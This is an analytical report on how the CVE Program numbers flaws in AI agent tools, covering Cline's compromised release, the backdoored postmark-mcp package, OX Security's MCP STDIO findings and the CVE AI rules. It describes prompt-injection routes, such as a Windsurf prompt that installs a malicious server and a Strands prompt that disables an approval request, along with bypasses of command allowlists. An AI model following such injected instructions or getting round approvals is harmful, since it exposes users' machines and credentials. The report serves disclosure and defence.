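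None of this proves how the attacker first got in. Khan considers the issue-reading job "the most obvious path" but only presumes that the person who used it also published version 2.3.0. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw and reports that a third party used the exposed token, but doesn't explain how they got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. It is well established that the attacker used a stolen token, but prompt injection is only the most likely way they got it.

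### What the CVE rules allow

Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.8, they may treat products "modified to become malicious" as vulnerabilities, such as trojan horses, backdoors and similar supply-chain compromises. Because the second rule only permits this, a CNA can refuse to assign a CVE number to a compromised product without breaking the rule. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes both rules with the same wording under their earlier numbers, 4.1.8 and 4.1.9.

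Rule 4.1.8 seems to fit postmark-mcp better, because the early versions worked without stealing anything and the later ones had a backdoor. The rule doesn't require that someone other than the author made the change. "General purpose" also describes ransomware or a password stealer better than it describes a server that did a specific, useful job for its users.

postmark-mcp could also be seen as malicious from the start. Postmark describes it as a fake package whose author "built trust over 15 versions" before adding the backdoor, which would make the clean versions part of the deception. The two-day gap supports this view but doesn't prove what phanpak intended at the beginning. If a CNA had to establish an author's intentions before choosing a rule, it couldn't decide many cases. The contents of each version are much easier to check, and they support applying rule 4.1.8.

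A CNA could probably have assigned postmark-mcp a CVE ID, but none seems to have done so at the time. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) has "CVE not available" in place of an ID. A CVE record would have had to distinguish the malicious package from Postmark's genuine server, which has the same name. It could have done so by giving the registry's address along with the package name, as JFrog's record for mcp-remote does.

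Cline's unauthorised release is a clearer case of modification, because an outsider changed an honest company's product. It is uncertain whether the result was malicious. Rizwan insists that no malicious code reached any user. But installing an AI agent on people's machines without permission violates at least an implicit security policy, and the unauthorised act could reasonably be called malicious even if the added software was harmless. A CNA could have assigned a CVE number here too, but Rizwan mentions only a GitHub advisory in the post-mortem.

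CNAs do use the permission for other products. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* counts 555 CVE records for embedded malicious code (CWE-506). One, from October 2026, covers Rank Math SEO PRO, a plugin for WordPress websites. Only some copies of version 3.0.123 were malicious, so the record gives the 11-hour period when people may have downloaded one. CIRCL's *Embedded Malicious Code* includes a record for the compromised 2017 release of CCleaner, a cleanup program for Windows. That record was published in October 2025, too late to warn users, but it gives the event a common name.

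The prompt injection in Cline's GitHub job is a weaker candidate for a CVE number than Comment and Control. Guan's attack worked against products that other projects had installed, whereas Cline's flaw was in how one company had set up its own job, including a setting that let strangers trigger it. In CERT/CC's terms, that is an insecure instance rather than a flawed product, even though the mistake put everyone who installed Cline at risk.

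### Registers for malicious packages

Other registers cover some of this gap. OSV also includes entries for malicious packages, with identifiers that begin with MAL. These entries come from a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation, which accepts reports from several companies. Each entry lists the package and its malicious versions, so a scanner can check whether any of them are installed.

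OSV published *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) as entry MAL-2025-47604 on 26 September 2025, a day after Koi's report. OSV describes the package in one sentence as having "turned malicious" in version 1.0.16, and lists that version and all later ones as affected, with no fixed version. The entry contains less than most CVE records, but enough for a scanner to find the package, and nobody had to decide which CVE rule applied.

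GitHub catalogues its own advisories under identifiers that begin with GHSA. It keeps malware separate from ordinary vulnerabilities, but the Cline release appeared in both groups. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reproduces GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7, which GitHub had filed among its reviewed advisories by 19 February. OSV's malicious-package entry for Cline, MAL-2026-1380, records that the same advisory came from GitHub's malware feed in September.

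That entry, OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), also has a misleading publication date of 19 February. The earliest of its three sources arrived on 12 March, more than three weeks after the release. A scanner that checked only malicious-package entries might therefore have missed version 2.3.0 while people were still cleaning up. One that also checked GitHub's ordinary advisories could have found it sooner.

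Some databases now bring these identifiers together. GCVE's database, which also holds CVE records, includes a copy of the same malicious-package entry, *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026). A company that tracks only CVE numbers would still have missed the entry.

### Why an upgrade is not enough

For mcp-remote, the main remedy was to install a newer version. The other two packages needed different responses.

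| | mcp-remote | postmark-mcp | Cline CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 1.0.16 and later | 2.3.0 |
| Clean newer version | 0.1.16 | None | 2.4.0 |
| Identifier | CVE-2025-6514 | MAL-2025-47604 | GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7, MAL-2026-1380 |
| What users had to do | Update | Remove the package and replace credentials | Update and remove OpenClaw |

Updating postmark-mcp from 1.0.16 to 1.0.18 would have left the backdoor in place. Going back to an earlier version would have stopped the copying, but the user would still have been running code from someone who had stolen other people's mail. Snyk advised people to consider removing the author's 31 other packages too.

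Removing the package stops further theft but can't recover emails already stolen. Those emails may have contained password-reset links, access keys or customers' details, so Snyk and Koi both told users to replace any credentials that had passed through the package. Snyk also recommended replacing the Postmark token that the server used to send mail. The published code doesn't send that token to the attacker, but the server had access to it, and replacing a token is much less trouble than dealing with a stolen one. Users could search their email logs for the attacker's address to see which messages had leaked.

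Updating Cline replaced the modified package but left OpenClaw on the machine, so users had to remove it separately. Rizwan reports that the attacker didn't access any user data, so users had no particular reason to replace their own credentials. Cline, however, had to revoke the right one of its own tokens. Otherwise, the attacker could have published another malicious version straight after version 2.4.0.

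Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its releases now come with an attestation, a signed statement that links each version to the source code and the automated job that produced it. Plate recommends that users watch for packages that suddenly lose their attestation, which can reveal a release made with a stolen token. This check would have been less useful for postmark-mcp, because its author could have attested to the malicious version as easily as to the clean ones.

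A CVE record can include advice of this kind. The record for Rank Math SEO PRO, for example, includes the company's instruction to treat any website that activated the malicious plugin as compromised. But an administrator who sees a CVE number in a scanner's report will often just install the next version. If passwords were stolen, the problem can then look solved even though those passwords still work.

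## The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

An MCP client starts a server on the user's own machine by running a command. This is by design, unlike the flaw in mcp-remote, which let a stranger's server run a command. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that this design had made many products vulnerable. It blamed the protocol, but Anthropic, which created MCP, disagreed.

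The number of CVE IDs depends on which side of this dispute is right. Under the CVE Program's rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable product gets its own ID if developers can use MCP's specification securely, but all the products share one ID if developers can't.

### The command in the configuration

MCP's local connection method is STDIO, short for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The host's configuration contains a command, such as "python", and arguments, such as the name of a file to run. The client runs the command to start the server, then exchanges messages with it over those channels. Developers usually use a ready-made library, called a software development kit (SDK), to handle this. MCP has official SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages.

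The SDK runs any command it receives. The technical version of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after running it. The SDK can hardly check beforehand, because the obvious way to find out whether a program is an MCP server is to start it.

On a personal computer this is usually harmless, because whoever edits the configuration could run the same command directly. It becomes dangerous when a product runs on a company's server and lets visitors fill in the configuration. A visitor can then run commands on that server with the product's permissions, which often include access to files, passwords and keys.

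OX came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users enter their own STDIO servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, OX first suspected a LangChain library that GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP, then traced the behaviour to the underlying MCP SDK.

### Seventeen products and four routes

OX Security published its report on 15 April 2026, the same day that Guan published Comment and Control. An August version of OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 products, three of them unnamed. Twelve of the 17 have CVE IDs.

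| How an outsider's command arrives | Products | With a CVE ID |
|---|---|---|
| The product's settings accept a command | 11 | 8 |
| The product permits only certain commands, but the attacker gets around the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt injection changes a coding tool's configuration | 1 | 1 |
| The settings page doesn't offer STDIO, but the server still accepts it | 3 | 1 |

LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, is in the first row. It gives a session token to anyone who opens its web page, so an attacker needs no password to add a server. OX Security reported this on 11 January and received the first direct acknowledgement 66 days later, on 18 March. LangFlow is one of the five products without an ID.

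Flowise's developers knew about the risk, so they permitted only a few programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these protections in one step by using npx, a permitted program that runs JavaScript packages but will also run other commands if given a suitable argument.

Letta's settings page offered only web-based connections, but its server also accepted STDIO. This let OX run a command on Letta's live service by altering a request after it left the browser. Letta has patched that service, but the advisory still lists every version of the open-source program as affected.

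The prompt injection was in Windsurf, a coding tool. The victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website, and the site then serves hidden instructions to Windsurf. Windsurf follows them by adding a malicious server to its own configuration and starting it. OX calls this "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to approve the change, although they do have to copy the prompt. OX found similar behaviour in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools required at least one approval, and none received an ID for this finding.

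An overview by OX Security, which has the same title as the technical article, gives a different fourth route. OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. A later OX summary reports that only GitHub's registry blocked the submission, but doesn't explain what happened at the remaining one. The experiment is good evidence of poor vetting but weak evidence against STDIO, because people who install a malicious local server run its code however the client connects to it.

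### What OX showed and what it estimated

| Figure | What OX counted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Live services on which OX ran commands | Demonstrated |
| 12 | Listed products with CVE IDs | Anyone can look up the IDs |
| Over 915 | LangFlow installations reachable from the internet | Found with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
| Over 7,000 | Publicly accessible servers | Total given without a method |
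| Up to 200,000 | Vulnerable installations | Upper estimate given without a method |
| Over 150 million | Downloads | Doesn't count people or running programs |

The first two rows are enough to establish a serious problem, but the last two are weak evidence of how many systems an outsider could attack. One developer can download an SDK hundreds of times, and a product that always starts the same server isn't vulnerable however often people download it. The estimate of 200,000 servers is also almost 30 times the number that are publicly accessible. The others are presumably on private networks or personal machines, where an attacker would first need another way in.

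People stated the estimate more firmly as they repeated it. OX Security's later summary changed "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations to "200K+ exposed servers", which turned an upper limit into a lower one. VentureBeat's headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, omits "up to", and the article's text applies the number to developers instead of servers.

Accounts of the disclosures also differ. OX claims more than 30 disclosures and more than ten CVE IDs. SecurityWeek reports that more than 30 disclosures were accepted and more than ten flaws were patched. But OX's advisory lists 13 projects that rejected its findings, and OX's overview marks only three of the ten listed flaws as patched. Six are marked "reported", and for the tenth, in the agent-building framework Upsonic, the developers had added a warning.

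### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has published little about the dispute. According to VentureBeat, its only word on record was "expected". Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat's request for comment. OX Security paraphrases Anthropic as also saying that the way STDIO runs commands is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking their input.

ITPro quotes a longer statement to OX, in which Anthropic wrote that it does "not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". This reasoning makes sense for Claude Code, where a user approves a change to the configuration file, but it doesn't address the complaint about LangFlow, where no user approves anything. Anthropic may therefore have been responding to only one of OX's findings.

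The *Ox Security Report* from flyingpenguin collects the clearer reasons that other projects gave. LangChain said application authors are responsible for validating input from untrusted sources. FastMCP, another library for building on MCP, replied that STDIO "spawns a subprocess by design". Cursor pointed out that the user must accept the change to the configuration file.

OX replies that developers aren't security engineers and that tens of thousands of them can't be expected to discover this risk on their own. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, sided with OX, telling Infosecurity Magazine that the findings exposed "a shocking gap" in the security of basic AI infrastructure.

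After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to recommend using STDIO adapters with caution, and repeated that developers are responsible for securing their code. The protocol still seems to start local servers the same way. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) lists the main improvements in the July revision as easier scaling over the web, a standard login system and user interfaces supplied by servers. None of these would stop a client from running a dangerous command. Kale, who builds agent systems, thinks the revision moves even more of the security work from the protocol to developers.

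### Can developers use STDIO securely?

OX Security answers this question with its own code examples. In the one labeled "intended behavior", the developer writes the command and its arguments into the program, while in the one labeled "bad practice", the program takes both from a user. The first is safe as long as the server it starts is safe, because no outsider can influence what runs.

The question is harder for a product that lets people connect servers of their own choice, because its developer can't write every command in advance. But the product could let only administrators add local servers, offer everyone else web-based connections, or run each user's servers in a sandbox. OX also recommends sandboxing, and advises developers to block outside input or limit it to trusted, preconfigured commands.

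So there is a secure way to use STDIO, though some products would have to drop a feature. The test in Rule 4.2.14 is only whether a secure way exists, even if it is difficult or sacrifices some features. MD5 is different because no amount of care by a developer would make its fingerprints reliable again.

OX argues mostly from how often developers get this wrong. Mistakes in seventeen products are a good reason to improve the SDK, but they don't show that secure use is impossible. A CNA that is unsure whether the SDK can be used securely should still assign separate IDs, because rule 4.2.14 makes that the default in such cases.

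The developers' side also has a weakness. "Sanitising" input usually means removing the characters that would turn data into a command, as Django should have done with the band number. With STDIO, the outsider supplies the whole command, so there is no harmless data to preserve. Flowise tried sanitising and failed. Developers need to decide who may choose the command, and advice to sanitise input can distract them from that.

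LangChain's position also implies that an application which fails to validate outside input has a vulnerability of its own. To be consistent, people who defend the SDK this way should support CVE IDs for LangFlow and Letta rather than treat the behaviour as expected in those applications too.

Some applications have a better defence. OX Security lists OpenHands, PromptFoo and Firebase Studio among the projects that rejected its findings. The reasons it collected include that a product is designed to run users' code, or runs it in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but warns that attackers could still use the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If the product already lets any user run code, this mining is closer to abuse of an account than to a vulnerability, because the attacker gains no new access.

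### Shared code or an insecure default?

OX could still get a single ID under rule 4.2.13, which forbids CNAs from assigning more than one ID when several products "share the vulnerable code". Most of the affected products pass commands to the same SDK. If the vulnerable code is the SDK function that launches those commands, CNAs should have assigned one ID instead of the existing twelve.

But the developers made different mistakes. LangFlow gave strangers a token, Letta's server accepted a connection type that its settings page didn't offer, and Flowise permitted a program that could run others. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many language models, fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7 while the SDK's behaviour stayed the same. This suggests that the flaws can be fixed independently and deserve separate IDs.

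It isn't conclusive, because a change to the SDK might fix several of them at once. Semgrep argued in 2024 that the definition of "independently fixable" is too vague for shared protocols. A protocol update may fix every product in theory and still be unrealistic. The rules don't specify which fix counts when a flaw could be fixed in either of two places. The defaults for doubtful cases also differ. A CNA that can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign one ID, under rule 4.2.12, but a CNA that can't tell whether products share vulnerable code should assign separate IDs. The second default seems the better guide here because, like the matching default in rule 4.2.14, it deals specifically with flaws in several products.

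OX's list of related flaws reported by other people is also evidence against assigning a single ID. One of those flaws is CVE-2025-54136, in which Cursor kept an approval after the command had changed. OX seems to group flaws by their result, an unwanted command run through STDIO, but the CVE rules separate them by what a developer has to fix.

Rule 4.1.3 (4.1.4 in older versions), on insecure default settings, covers surprising or poorly documented behaviour, so it could justify a CVE ID for the SDK even if the applications kept theirs. OX complains that the SDK gave developers no warning, and Anthropic added its advice to be cautious only after OX's report.

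However, the rule covers default configuration *settings*, and the SDK has no default command. Nothing runs until a developer supplies one, and most developers would expect a field named "command" to run a command. A CNA could perhaps treat the missing safeguard as a default, but that stretches the wording. The rule fits LangFlow much better, since its normal set-up lets a stranger reach the dangerous setting.

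OX Security proposed two changes to the SDK. Under the first, developers would list permitted commands for users to choose from. That would work if the list also fixed the arguments, but it would break desktop programs whose users add servers freely. Under the second, developers would have to switch on an option with "unsafe" in its name before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. A careless developer could still switch it on, but would at least see the warning in its name. OX claims that a single change would "instantly" protect every project that depends on the SDK, but each project would have to adopt the new version, and its users would then have to update.

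### What a customer with five products would see

Suppose a company runs five of the affected products on a server that outsiders can reach. The table uses the version information in OX's August advisory.

| Product | CVE ID | Status | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 | Update |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in 0.72.0 | Stop outsiders from defining tasks |
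| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | All versions affected | Block outside access |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | All versions affected | Block outside access |
| LangFlow | None | All versions affected | Block outside access, if it learns of the flaw |

With separate IDs, a scanner could report four problems, and the company could close the one for LiteLLM after updating. The scanner would probably miss LangFlow, because Rule 4.2.14 requires an ID for each *known* vulnerable product. Someone first has to test the product and get a CNA to accept the result.

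A single ID that named the SDK could help find LangFlow, because a scanner could report every program that includes the SDK. But the scanner would also report programs that aren't vulnerable because they only ever start one fixed server. It would keep reporting LiteLLM after its repair, since the repaired version still contains the SDK, and the company's staff might learn to ignore the warning.

A single record could instead list each product with its own version range. That would avoid the false alarms, but one CNA would have to track fixes by suppliers that don't work together. Even if the SDK's maintainers released a fix, the company would still need an update to each of the five products. Under Rule 4.1.11, updating a library doesn't create a new vulnerability in the products that use it, and their advisories should cite the library's CVE ID.

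Separate IDs are the better choice for this company, provided the records refer to each other. Rule 4.1.14 recommends that CNAs explain how IDs are related when that would be useful. If the LiteLLM record mentioned similar STDIO mistakes in other products, an administrator would have a reason to check LangFlow too.

The table in OX Security's overview lists Bisheng and Jaaz under the same ID, CVE-2026-33224, and marks Bisheng as patched. The advisory gives Jaaz a separate ID, CVE-2026-30616, and lists all versions as affected. A reader who saw only the table could conclude that the two products share code and that Jaaz will get the same fix.

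### Who could organise a repair

Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to VentureBeat. OX reported LangFlow's flaw the following month, but in its articles it still treats Anthropic as the party that decides whether the protocol changes. That may be realistic, since Anthropic's engineers know the SDKs well, but the donation means Anthropic no longer has sole responsibility for MCP.

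The change of steward also affects who could first assign a CVE ID to a flaw in the SDK, since Anthropic may no longer be the CNA with the most suitable scope. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a supplier that is a CNA and finds a vulnerability in a library it uses must notify the library's supplier and let it assign first, if that supplier is also a CNA. A supplier that agreed with OX would therefore have to leave the first decision to the SDK's maintainers, who may not consider the flaw a vulnerability. If they refused to assign an ID to a flaw that was already public, the question would go to a Root.

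OX's articles describe repeated appeals to Anthropic for a patch, but they do not mention requesting a CVE ID for the SDK or using the CVE Program's dispute procedure. Either step would have tested OX's claim against rule 4.2.14. OX would probably have lost, but it would have received a reasoned answer from someone other than the companies whose software it was criticising.

A CVE ID wouldn't oblige anyone to change the SDK. The foundation is better placed to organise a change, because it can bring together the maintainers of the SDKs and the companies that depend on them. A warning option like the one OX proposed would be a modest start. The maintainers could add it to each SDK, switched on by default so that existing programs keep working, and later require developers to choose a setting. The July revision came with a 12-month deprecation policy, so a stricter rule might take at least a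 year if the same notice period applied. In the meantime, a coordinator such as CERT/CC could contact the suppliers of individual products, which can fix their own flaws without waiting for the protocol to change.

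## How the CVE Program has responded

### What the CVE list contains

Very few CVE records relate to AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorted about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 using a group of AI agents, in which one proposes a category and another criticises the choice.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
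| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

"Supply chain" here means conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, so the bug in mcp-remote would probably belong there. "Adversarial AI" covers attacks on the AI itself. Maugeri matched those records to a list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and saw more effort to publish such flaws from 2024 onwards.

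The adversarial share is so small that even a low error rate in classification would distort it substantially. If the agents misclassified one in every 500 unrelated records as adversarial, about 250 of the 670 records in that category would be errors.

The line between the two AI categories is also hard to draw. An August 2026 record in CIRCL's database describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's library for building agents, which normally asks for a person's approval before running Python code. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call the Python tool through a second tool, which runs calls in batches, and pass along a setting that turned off the approval request. Amazon classified this as prompt injection, but the flaw would fit either category because the library's developers could presumably fix it like any other bug, by stopping the second tool from passing on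 that setting.

Some of NIST's attack types had few CVE records, and Maugeri calls for more research on them and more detailed CVE entries. Research alone wouldn't add the missing records. Carlini and colleagues published their extraction attack in 2024 and Guan published Comment and Control in 2026, but neither led to a record that a study like this could count. The CVE list includes only flaws that have been given a CVE number, so 0.52 percent is a poor guide to how common adversarial flaws are.

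### The AI Working Group's playbook

According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, specialists in AI and in vulnerabilities formed the CVE AI Working Group in August 2024 to work out which flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers.

Progress has been slow. In January 2025 the group was drafting a document for the CVE Board, which oversees the program and approves its rules. The CVE Board (2025) planned to base its advice to CNAs on the document once members agreed on it. The Board wanted to publish a blog post first so that the formal guidance wouldn't surprise anyone.

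By October the group had a draft "playbook" for organisations that release products containing AI. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 1 October give prompt injection and model deserialisation bugs as examples of what it covers. In a model deserialisation bug, code hidden in a model file runs when a program loads the file. These bugs are the easier case because the fault is in the loading program, which developers can repair.

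The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use a model, not in the model itself. For prompt injection, this suggests assigning a CVE number to an application such as Copilot instead of the model behind it, much as NVIDIA proposes. That is a sensible starting point, but almost any agent that reads outside text will sometimes follow instructions in it, so a CNA still has to decide how much access an agent must have, or how often an attack must work, before this behaviour counts as a vulnerability.

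The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. People easily confuse the three when discussing prompt injection. In EchoLeak, the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text was closest to a weakness, and the email was the exploit. The vulnerability was that Copilot processed that text together with confidential files and let the answer reach an outside server.

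Board members also broadly supported a proposal to add case studies of CVE assignments to the program's website. EchoLeak would pair well with Comment and Control, since both leaked secrets through prompt injection but only EchoLeak received a CVE number.

In October 2025 the Board was still discussing whether the playbook should be a white paper or a blog post, and it isn't clear whether the CVE Program ever published it. The August 2026 rules refer CNAs to six other documents, on matters such as disputes and discontinued products, but none is specifically about AI.

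### What changed in the rules

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, contains nothing specific about language models or prompt injection. Rule 4.2.3, on types of technology, hasn't changed since version 4.0. But several general changes affect AI products.

| Situation | Version 4.0 (2024) | Version 4.2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets past a detector | Not a vulnerability, unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern | Not a vulnerability, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw |
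| A product has insecure default settings | Should count as a vulnerability | Should still count, but CNAs may exempt settings that are consistently documented and widely known |
| A CNA accepts that a private flaw is a vulnerability but won't number it | The requester must open a dispute | A requester that is a suitable CNA can assign the number or ask a CNA of last resort |
| A CNA accepts requests only under terms that restrict publication | No specific rule | The CNA loses its right of first refusal |

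Under the 2024 wording, if a supplier advertised that its filter caught a particular kind of hostile instruction and the filter missed one, a CNA could call that a vulnerability. The new wording drops this example. CNAs can still consider whether a flaw violates a security "policy or claim", so an exaggerated claim may still matter, but the finder would have to argue that it does.

The guidance on default settings probably matters most for agents, since much of their danger comes from the tools they can use and what they can do without asking. CNAs must now make reasonable efforts to understand a product's defaults, and should consider how people commonly use the product. If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed. But the new exemption could reward a supplier for documenting a dangerous default instead of changing it.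 The Board had already listed a vote on insecure defaults as a future topic in January 2025.

The change for private flaws would have been relevant to Guan's reports. Google accepted the one about Gemini, but if Guan had wanted a CVE number before publication, the only option under the older rules would have been to open a dispute. The wording of the new option seems to require the requester to be a CNA, so an independent researcher may still have to open a dispute, or publish the flaw and rely on the 72-hour deadlines.

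The rule on restrictive terms could help more researchers. Bug bounties often require finders to keep a flaw secret until the company agrees to publication. A CNA can still run such a programme, but it now needs a separate way to request a number that doesn't impose those terms. (The program's editing was less careful than its drafting. Rule 4.2.9 still sends readers to a rule 4.1.15, which disappeared in the renumbering.)

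### Two new CNAs

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, announced in April 2026 that it had become a CNA. *CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (Dumbris, 2026) reported that the scope of the CSAI Foundation, the CSA's foundation for AI security, explicitly included MCP servers as a class. That would have filled a gap, because many MCP servers come from small developers who aren't CNAs.

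The Cloud Security Alliance's initial scope as a CNA is "vulnerabilities in our software tools", according to *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). CNAs must not assign CVE numbers outside their scope, so the developer of an unrelated MCP server can't get one from CSA. The foundation is organising research with existing CNAs on how to coordinate the handling of flaws in agents, which may explain the impression that CSA's scope is broader. CSA could ask for a broader scope later, but the CVE Program would have to approve it.

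The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) policy *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* is an example of how a CNA can decide which prompt injection reports to accept. It invites reports about the prompts and system instructions that CSA publishes. It accepts reports of prompt injection that "bypasses an intended security control", unauthorised use of tools and theft of data. It excludes general observations about a model's behaviour with no specific security impact.

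By this test, EchoLeak and Comment and Control would both count as vulnerabilities, but most jailbreaks wouldn't. The test has no minimum success rate and doesn't require a complete fix. A published prompt can also have a vulnerability even if it contains no conventional code. But people can dispute what was "intended", because the supplier knows best what it intended and may not have written it down.

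Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), it can assign CVE IDs to flaws in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. That includes Claude Code, for which GitHub had assigned a CVE ID a month earlier, and presumably the hosted Claude service.

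Callahan presents the appointment mainly as a way to handle the many flaws Claude has found in other people's software, but the scope doesn't fit that purpose. If Claude finds a bug in the operating system FreeBSD, Anthropic has to get the CVE number from another CNA, unless Anthropic also distributes the affected software.

### Suppliers that number their own flaws

A supplier that becomes a CNA can more quickly assign CVE IDs to the flaws it accepts, as Django did. But it also makes the first decision on flaws it might prefer not to publicise.

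Anthropic now has duties under the CVE rules that it didn't have when Guan reported Comment and Control. It must answer requests for CVE numbers promptly, publish guidance on how it assigns them, and give a finder the number if it assigns one. It also needs a place to publish its advisories where anyone can read them without logging in.

Under these duties, Anthropic can still decide that a prompt injection isn't a vulnerability. Before July 2026, a finder could have asked a CNA with no commercial interest in Claude, such as MITRE, for a CVE number. That CNA now has to let Anthropic decide first. Google and GitHub were already CNAs when they received Guan's reports, and neither assigned a number. Microsoft, also a CNA at the time, did assign one to EchoLeak. A company's status as a CNA is therefore a weak guide to how it will treat difficult cases.

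Suppliers can most easily refuse when they can describe the behaviour as part of the product. In the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues studied, AI companies excluded issues related to AI features half the time, more often than any other category. They also tended to update their policies on AI risks only some time after those risks had appeared in academic papers and real incidents.

A finder can dispute a refusal, but the Board has doubts about the dispute process. In October 2025, members discussed records that remain disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, while others preferred to show both arguments in the record and let users judge. Showing both arguments works for a disputed record, but a refused prompt injection has no record to add them to.

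The rules don't require CNAs to publish their refusals either, so outsiders can't compare how often Anthropic, Google and Microsoft turn down requests or see whether they give the same reasons. Even a yearly count of refusals by reason would help, and it wouldn't have to reveal any unfixed flaws.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

People use "AI vulnerability" to mean either a flaw in an AI product, whoever finds it, or a flaw that AI finds in other software. A prompt injection in Copilot is the first kind. If a language model finds an SQL injection in Django, the flaw is in Django, and the procedure that handled Nakkouch's report can handle it. Much of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns flaws that AI finds, because there are so many of them.

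Researcher Jerry Gamblin expected 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws on its own. Epoch AI (2026) found that June had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as the busiest month before the announcement.

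Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. It knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent. The findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had both. Some of the unfixed flaws were presumably recent, but the volunteers who maintain these projects clearly have a lot of work to do.

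The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about this on 30 July, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants described reports increasing tenfold or more, duplicates, false positives that looked professional, and burnout. Flaws in AI products hardly featured, though a short list of survey answers includes "prompt attacks" and data leakage.

Many of the same people handle reports of AI vulnerabilities and conventional ones. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that CNAs of last resort may have to decide cases with incomplete information, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for an abandoned project. These CNAs may also have to step in when an AI supplier refuses to assign a CVE number. A prompt injection that rarely works takes longer to reproduce than a reliable crash, so a CNA with a backlog has a reason to postpone the report.

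At the forum, Gamblin argued against treating the growth as a catastrophe, because CVE exists to name flaws and only a small fraction of them need urgent action. Companies that use the catalogue can therefore ignore most of it, but a CNA's staff still have to assess each report to decide whether it deserves a record.

Many participants wanted more automation, and some already use AI to draft records and reproduce flaws. But Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models used to sort reports can misclassify them or be manipulated. A CNA would repeat Cline's mistake if it gave tools to a model that reads reports from strangers.

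### A pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE IDs to some of the flaws that their models find in other suppliers' products. It has an initial period of six months, followed by a review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings and give each flaw a weakness type.

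Before assigning a number, a participant has to check who else is responsible:

1. If the supplier is a CNA, the participant can't assign the number.
2. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the participant should work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the participant tells it that it can choose one. The participant can assign the number itself after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

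The pilot could help users of small agent tools. The CVE Program recommends that participants look at products whose suppliers don't respond or aren't CNAs, which probably include many MCP servers. But the pilot wouldn't let AI companies act as a check on each other. Now that Anthropic is a CNA, a competitor in the pilot couldn't assign a CVE ID to a flaw in Claude Code.

One of the pilot's requirements could also exclude flaws like Comment and Control. Participants must not assign a CVE number if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support. Anthropic now advises people to use its security review only on trusted pull requests, so it could say that it doesn't support installations in projects that accept pull requests from strangers. CNAs outside the pilot have more freedom to consider how people actually use a product.

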